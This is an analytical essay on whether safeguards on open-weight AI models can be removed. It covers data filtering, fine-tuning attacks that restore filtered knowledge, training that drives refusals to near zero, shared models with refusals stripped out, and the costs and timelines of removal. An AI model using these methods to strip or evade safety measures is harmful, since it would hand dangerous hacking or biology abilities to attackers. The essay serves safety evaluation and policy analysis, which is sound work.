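O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what the filtering had left out. They fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific papers about the subject, going through the collection twice, which took 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They report that the models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas other researchers had defeated earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

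Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores. The same training quickly defeated a method that suppresses knowledge after a model has learned it. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models, not just suppressed.

Attacks on the models' internal states were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the choices were hidden. The researchers suspect that these attacks mostly taught the models tricks for taking the test. They also added false biology to the training data to try to make the models even harder to teach, but this had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores.

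In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is still a small obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 if each processor rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable training data to be the main obstacle. Building WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. They leave open how much of it an attacker would need.

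### The same model in 126 steps

Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model when they compared SpecDef with earlier defenses, and it relearned much faster. At the highest learning rate, it reached their target of 60 percent after an average of 126 steps of six questions each. That is about 756 questions, less than one pass through the training set. The two teams tested the same model on different tasks.

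| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | 24,453 scientific papers | 1,020 questions from the test itself |
| Learning rate | One | Two, one lower and one higher than O'Brien's |
| Questions used for scoring | Those that are hard to guess, and a version with the choices hidden | 255 held-out questions from the full test |
| Score before the attack | About 35%, and 24% with the choices hidden | 41% |
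| Target | None fixed | 60% |
| Outcome | Resisted for 10,000 steps | 60% after 126 steps at the higher rate, 48% after 510 steps at the lower |

The training data probably matters most. A model trained on papers has to learn the relevant facts from among millions of words about other things. Rosati's attack trained the model on short questions and answers written by the same experts who wrote the scoring questions. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of unlearning, also finds that attacks are strong when the attacker has the examples the model unlearned, and that they recover far less with indirect substitutes.

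The target was also unusual, because the unfiltered model had scored only 52.8 percent on the full test. A filtered model that reaches 60 percent has therefore gained more points than the filter took away, and some of them may come from guessing better. About 32 percent of the questions are guessable from the choices alone. If the model learned to get all of those right, the share of the remaining questions it would need is

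(0.60 − 0.32) / 0.68 ≈ 41 percent

That is only about 6 points above its starting score on those questions, and slightly below the unfiltered model's score. The real model probably improved on both kinds of question, but we can't tell from its total score how much it improved on each.

The gain in Rosati's test must have come from something more specific to these questions than general practice with multiple-choice tests, such as their subject matter or the habits of the people who wrote them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the weakly filtered and unfiltered models almost 100,000 practice documents in that format, the models' scores on the harder questions rose by only about 2 points.

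The learning rate made a large difference too. At the lower of Rosati's two rates, the model was still at 48 percent when training ended, while at the higher rate it passed 60 percent. O'Brien's rate was between the two, at twice the lower rate and two-thirds of the higher one. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses knowledge during pre-training, accounts for this by finding the fastest learning rate for each model separately, then comparing how much fine-tuning text each one needs with how much a filtered model needs.

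Both results can be correct. Raw papers are easy to find, but a model learns from them slowly. It learns faster from a thousand good questions with answers, which an expert has to write. Filtering is therefore a more serious obstacle to someone who lacks the knowledge than to someone who has it and wants a model that can pass it on.

### Missing knowledge can still be easy to learn

The best measure of what filtering adds is the difference between a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one under the same attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which Rosati also led, makes this comparison using O'Brien's models and the WMDP questions. The unfiltered model took a median of 125 updates to first answer 60 percent of its training questions correctly, and the strongly filtered model took 150. When training ended after 293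 updates, the unfiltered model scored 60.0 percent on held-out questions and the strongly filtered model scored 45.3 percent.

The researchers then made an easy change to the filtered model's weights that left its answers the same. After that, the model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered model, and its score on the held-out questions rose to 54.0 percent. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own. That conclusion seems too strong, because the experiment had only three short runs per model and did not repeat the long attack with scientific papers. A 6-point gap also remained on the held-out questions, though the runs varied enough that the gap may not mean much.

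Their theoretical argument is more convincing. It asks whether a model that contains no information about a task must be slow to learn it, and answers with a model that has a single weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model computes

prediction = a × x

error = ½ (a − 1)²

If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it always outputs 0, whatever the correct answer is. But the gradient there is −1, so one training step of size 1 changes a to 1 and makes every answer correct. The model learns this quickly because the input already contains the information it needs. Similarly, a strong chess model that was never trained on the Budapest Gambit has already learned the notation, the pieces and hundreds of other openings, so one example may be enough to teach it the moves.

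The paper says that any guarantee of slow learning would also have to limit how the attacker trains the model, but it does not say that filtering is useless.

### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A user can also paste the missing facts into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Suppressing the subject after training made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses held when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model.

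O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. That is true when one abstract contains the answer, as it did in this test. A real project would involve finding many sources, reconciling them and noticing what is missing. Reasoning models are good at such work, but the models tested had no chat or reasoning training, and each question needed only one answer.

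This weakness can be an advantage for a company that hosts its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive research only for users it trusts. But users who download the weights decide what the model reads.

### Skills that come with general ability

Filtering works best on facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast these facts with tendencies, such as writing insulting text, that don't depend on precise information. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team tested some of these models and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

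Hacking is harder to filter out than specialized biology because it depends heavily on ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot tried anyway with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor.

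The new model gained 48 points over its predecessor and would have gained 57.5 without the filtering, so removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The rest presumably came from better programming and reasoning, and from relevant text the filter missed. The reduction may still be worthwhile, since the model fails about twice as many of the tasks as it would have without filtering. But the scores don't measure how quickly someone could restore the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning, and a model this good at programming might need few examples.

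A reasoning model can work out some things it was never taught, but not others. For example, it can rediscover the Budapest Gambit by analysis, but it can't deduce the opening's name or who first played it. Dangerous fields contain both kinds of information. A model can find a flaw in a program by reading and testing the code. Much of biology, however, consists of measurements and laboratory experience that nobody can derive from first principles, although a capable model can sometimes make a good guess or design an experiment to find out.

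This suggests that filtering should work better against biological misuse than against hacking. The evidence is still limited, because O'Brien's models were too weak to work out the missing knowledge by reasoning, and Moonshot's results cover only one model.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that filtering biology data also has to be thorough. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability. It then removed the refusals from both models and compared them. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as expected from its general ability, so the halving had no substantial effect. A model trained on half as many papers on a subject can still learn most of what they have in common. OpenAI saw a possible benefit in this result, since an attacker might not gain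 much by putting the biology data back.

### Testing a model as if its refusals were gone

Even if refusals are easy to remove and filtering is incomplete, a developer can still test how dangerous the model would be without either safeguard. For its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and at most several million dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Its staff then took the role of this attacker, using the company's own reinforcement learning tools.

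The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and solve problems in the field. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk.

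In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four other tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the original gpt-oss.

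The cybersecurity training made almost no difference. The model scored below o3 on every test and, without hints, solved none of the exercises that required breaking into a simulated network. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on their own machine, but doing so on someone else's network would probably attract attention.

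Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, which has little to do with hacking. This is reassuring about gpt-oss but less so about later models, because developers train every new generation to do these things better. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score is consistent with that concern, although it comes from a different test.

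OpenAI's worst-case estimate could be too high or too low. The company didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Its staff acknowledge that teaching gpt-oss the documents they had filtered out might have made it more capable, but they didn't try this. They also used fairly simple tools and small training sets.

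*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which the research organization FAR.AI published in 2025, offers a way to repeat part of this exercise for other models. It measures a model's dangerous abilities before and after someone removes its safeguards. The difference is the safety gap. FAR.AI tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap widened as the models grew. For example, a small model and a large one might both score zero because they refuse every harmful question. Without refusals, the small one might answer 30 percent correctly and the large one 70 percent. The two would look equally safe if evaluators tested only the released versions.

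Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the American company's broader assessment of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company tested them for many kinds of harm, gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling, and fine-tuned the models to estimate their worst-case abilities. One of the four, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

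Thinking Machines Lab also wants to find out whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, either by selecting the training data or by changing the model after training. It hopes to do this only for abilities that depend on specialized knowledge, and calls the idea an active research question rather than an established solution.

Both companies mainly compared their models with what was already available. This is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each raise the best open-weight score on a dangerous task by 3 points, every developer can truthfully report a small change while the total rises by 30. OpenAI's researchers warned of this and recommended that developers also consider a model's absolute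 risk.

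## How far the comparison with copy protection carries

The history of copy protection suggests an argument about open-weight models, with four premises:

1. The attacker controls everything that runs the safeguard.
2. The safeguard and the ability it guards come in the same file.
3. Once one person removes the safeguard, everyone can use the result.
4. The developer cannot repair a model after releasing it.

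If all four premises are true, refusal behavior will not stop a determined attacker. This conclusion doesn't cover other safeguards or less determined people. Models also differ from films and games in ways that weaken some of the premises.

### Who owns the machine

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that restricting access can protect a closed model, but bad actors have access to an open one by default. Sealed hardware kept pirates out of the Xbox One for twelve years, but this defense is unavailable to open-weight models, because a model that runs only in sealed hardware is not open-weight.

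A better objection is that many attackers don't own a big enough machine, but this protects only the largest models, and only for a while. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, so most people would have to rent servers to run it, and the company that owns the servers could refuse them. To know which customers to refuse, it would have to inspect their computations. Smaller models don't require renting at all. jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, puts the hardware for running GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper relative of GLM-5.3, at $5,000 to $15,000. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

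Attackers may not need to use much of their control. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the task a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

### A film has to reach its viewer

The most important difference between the two cases is that an AI developer can leave the dangerous material out of the product, while a studio has to put the film on the disc. A model with almost no knowledge of dangerous pathogens can still be very useful, and developers can sell it because few customers would notice the gap. If filtering the training data works as well as it did in *Deep Ignorance*, an attacker who removes the refusals gets a model that complies but lacks the knowledge to help with pathogens.

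This doesn't make refusal harder to remove, and it probably works less well for hacking than for specialized biology. But developers still have some choice about hacking. Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company could have left that training out, but the model would then have been less useful to defenders and would probably still have learned some hacking from its other training.

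### Thousands of altered copies

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered to remove their refusals in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). By July there were more than 6,500, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Some are versions of the same model, so there are fewer distinct models.

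The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). These are his own figures, and one person may have downloaded many models.

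Sharing makes the cost of removing safeguards almost irrelevant to most users. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, puts that cost at about $1,200 for that model. If one person pays this and a thousand people download the result, the cost works out to $1.20 per download.

Hosting sites could make altered models harder to find, but so far they have done this inconsistently. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access to computers or write malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily fall under that rule, because people also want such models for harmless purposes. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same person's other altered models were still available, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users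 could download after accepting some conditions. The company did not explain the difference. It had responded similarly to complaints about models for making sexual deepfakes. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some of the models the magazine had identified, left others up and did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards on their own, but that distributing altered models to everyone is a different matter. Stricter hosting rules would therefore mainly affect people who can't or won't remove the safeguards themselves.

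The comparison with piracy exaggerates how quickly altered models lead to harm. A pirated film gives the viewer everything he wanted, but an altered model is only a tool, so the ability to do harm spreads faster than the harm. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a web page that Epoch AI's staff built with GLM-5.3, which could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page and then find a way to profit from their files.

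The comparison also understates how much harm a single failure could do. A publisher loses money one customer at a time, so it can tolerate some piracy. If the danger is an engineered pandemic, even one successful user could be too many.

### The model can't be fixed, but its targets can

After crackers break a game's protection, the publisher can improve the protection in its next game and keep old copies off its servers. An AI developer can publish corrected weights, but people who want the harmful behavior will keep the old ones.

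Most honest users soon abandon old models, as they do old games, because they want the best one available. Attackers can keep using an old model that meets their needs, so the next release doesn't repair it. Toner explains this by distinguishing policies aimed at the most advanced models at any given time from those aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. Once an unprotected model reaches that level, releasing a safer and more capable successor doesn't take the ability away.

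Defenders can, however, fix the flaws a model finds, as a browser's developer can fix flaws in the browser. This also takes time, and attackers can learn from the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

### What a delay is worth

Copy protection for a game provides most of its benefit in the first twelve weeks of sales, but an attacker may find a model as useful in its third year as in its first week. The value of delaying the attacker therefore depends on what other people do in the meantime.

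Suppose an unprotected model would cause $10 million of damage in its first month, and that defenders, once they start working, reduce the monthly damage by 5 percent each month. The total is

10 / (1 − 0.95) = $200 million

If the release comes three months later and the defenders use those months, the damage starts at 10 × 0.95³, or about $8.6 million a month, and totals about $171 million. If they start work only after the release, the damage still totals $200 million but begins three months later.

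Toner calls this preparation time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. She argues that society should use this time to become harder to hurt, rather than try to keep such models from malicious people forever. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their defenses, building the best models' abilities into widely used security software, and planning for recovery from major attacks. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and improving disease detection. She presents these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

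*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for such measures as a complement to limits on AI's abilities. Lawfare goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that restricting access is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defenses across society.

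Toner favors keeping the most advanced models private for a time to lengthen the buffer, and she wants better forecasts so that the buffer starts earlier. She warns that it may still be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

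On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56, on an Anthropic test that required a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

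The buffer therefore lasted about 143 days, of which Z.ai's delay contributed 14. None of it came from GLM-5.3's refusals. A safeguard that took a skilled person a week to remove would have lengthened the buffer by only about 5 percent.

The benefit of the five months is harder to judge. The 10,000 flaws found were not necessarily all fixed, and Fasano and colleagues don't compare the outcome with what would have happened without the head start. In early autumn Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and he now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs. The wave doesn't settle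 the question, because disclosures can rise when defenders find more flaws as well as when attackers do.

### How far open-weight models trail

The length of the buffer depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on a common index of general ability. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between its release and the first date a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. AISI compared models on hacking tasks instead.

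| Open-weight model | Test | How far behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | General index | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General index | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | General index | 95 days |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | General index | 175 days |

The general figures show no steady trend, but the gap in hacking has narrowed. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agrees about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model, released in June, similar to one from February.

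These figures could be off in either direction. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap longer, but defenders can't use that extra time unless they have access to those models or at least a warning. Public tests may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions.

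Past gaps also don't predict when open-weight models will match a sudden advance. AISI made this point about Mythos Preview in its analysis of GLM-5.2. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than two months after releasing GLM-5.2.

### The removal cost keeps falling

A developer who can't make removal impossible might try to make it cost at least $10,000 for three years, while defenders prepare. Computing gets cheaper in the meantime, so removal has to cost more than that on the day of release:

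cost at release = $10,000 × g³

Here g is the factor by which the necessary computing gets cheaper each year. Epoch AI estimates that each year hardware delivers about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third. The cost at release must be about $27,000 if only hardware improves (g = 1.4), and about $741,000 if algorithms improve too (g = 4.2).

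No safeguard that researchers have tested comes close to either figure. The 10,000-step attack on O'Brien and colleagues' small filtered model cost between $100 and $200, depending on the price of renting processors. If the cost rose in proportion to model size, the same attack on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $20,000 today, based on the $200 estimate, and $270 three years later at the faster rate of decline. The cost might rise more slowly than model size, because larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn something.

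The faster rate is probably too pessimistic for a model that is already public, because much algorithmic progress comes from better ways of building new models, which don't help someone retrain an old one. But an attacker can also wait until a model with the same ability is cheaper to train, and the faster rate describes that case better. A model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $2.6 million in four years with hardware progress alone, and about $32,000 with algorithmic progress as well. Once removing a safeguard costs more than training a comparable model, an attacker has no reason to remove it.

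Usually the attacker doesn't have to train anything, because a competitor releases a suitable model first. Suppose Amazon had given Ergo, released on December 1, a safeguard that nobody could remove. Attackers could still have used Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been available for four weeks and scored higher on Raschka's index, 337 to 323. The safeguard would have protected the public only from abilities that Kimi lacked or that were equally well guarded in Kimi. However, Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of Kimi's training data, so these general scores don't show which model would be more useful to a hacker.

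Removing a safeguard also takes skill and suitable data, which may be more serious obstacles than computing, although AI agents can increasingly do the engineering. The price of removal may hardly matter to a group that can already afford a laboratory for biological weapons.

### Who is stopped

Refusals are most likely to stop **casual users**. Someone who downloads the ordinary model, asks a harmful question and gets a refusal may give up. Judging by the 13 million downloads, many others look for an altered copy, but even a short search deters some people.

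**Skilled attackers** have little reason to let safeguards stop them. A criminal group that expects to steal more than $1,200 can pay to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards, or use someone else's modified copy for free. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes how such groups could direct teams of AI agents through every stage of breaking into a network. If they run the model privately, no provider can see them preparing the attack. They are limited mainly by the victim's defenses and the difficulty of turning access into money.

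States can pay for everything needed to remove a model's safeguards, and some can obtain or train comparable models of their own, so a model's refusals are at most a minor inconvenience to them.

Whether it helps to stop only the casual users depends on who does most of the damage. Suppose 10,000 casual users would each do $500 of damage through scams or harassment, and five skilled groups would each do $1 million, for a total of $10 million. A refusal that deters 30 percent of the casual users prevents $1.5 million of damage, or 15 percent of the total, even if it stops none of the groups. That is well worth having if it inconveniences honest users little. If each group would instead do $1 billion of damage, the same refusal prevents 0.03 percent of the total.

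This helps make sense of Anthropic's criticism of Z.ai, its competitor. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that the lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. But anyone willing to spend $1,200 could have removed stronger refusals too, so the criticism is fair only with regard to people who would neither pay nor look for an altered copy.

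### When trust in a weak safeguard does damage

A safeguard can reduce harm and still leave the public worse off if the developer overestimates it. Suppose releasing a model would bring $50 million in benefits and, without any safeguard, cause $100 million in harm. A developer who knew this and cared about the public would keep the weights private. If the developer adds a safeguard and believes it will prevent 80 percent of the harm, the expected harm falls to $20 million and the release seems to be worth $30 million. But if the safeguard prevents only 10 percent, the harm is $90 million, and the public loses $40 million from a release that the developer would not have made without the safeguard.

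Governments can make a similar mistake. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from improving cybersecurity. If officials expect refusals to hold for a year when they hold for an afternoon, they may also postpone repairs they could have started at once.

Developers can avoid the error by assuming a model will refuse nothing when they decide whether to release it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then training it to refuse anyway.
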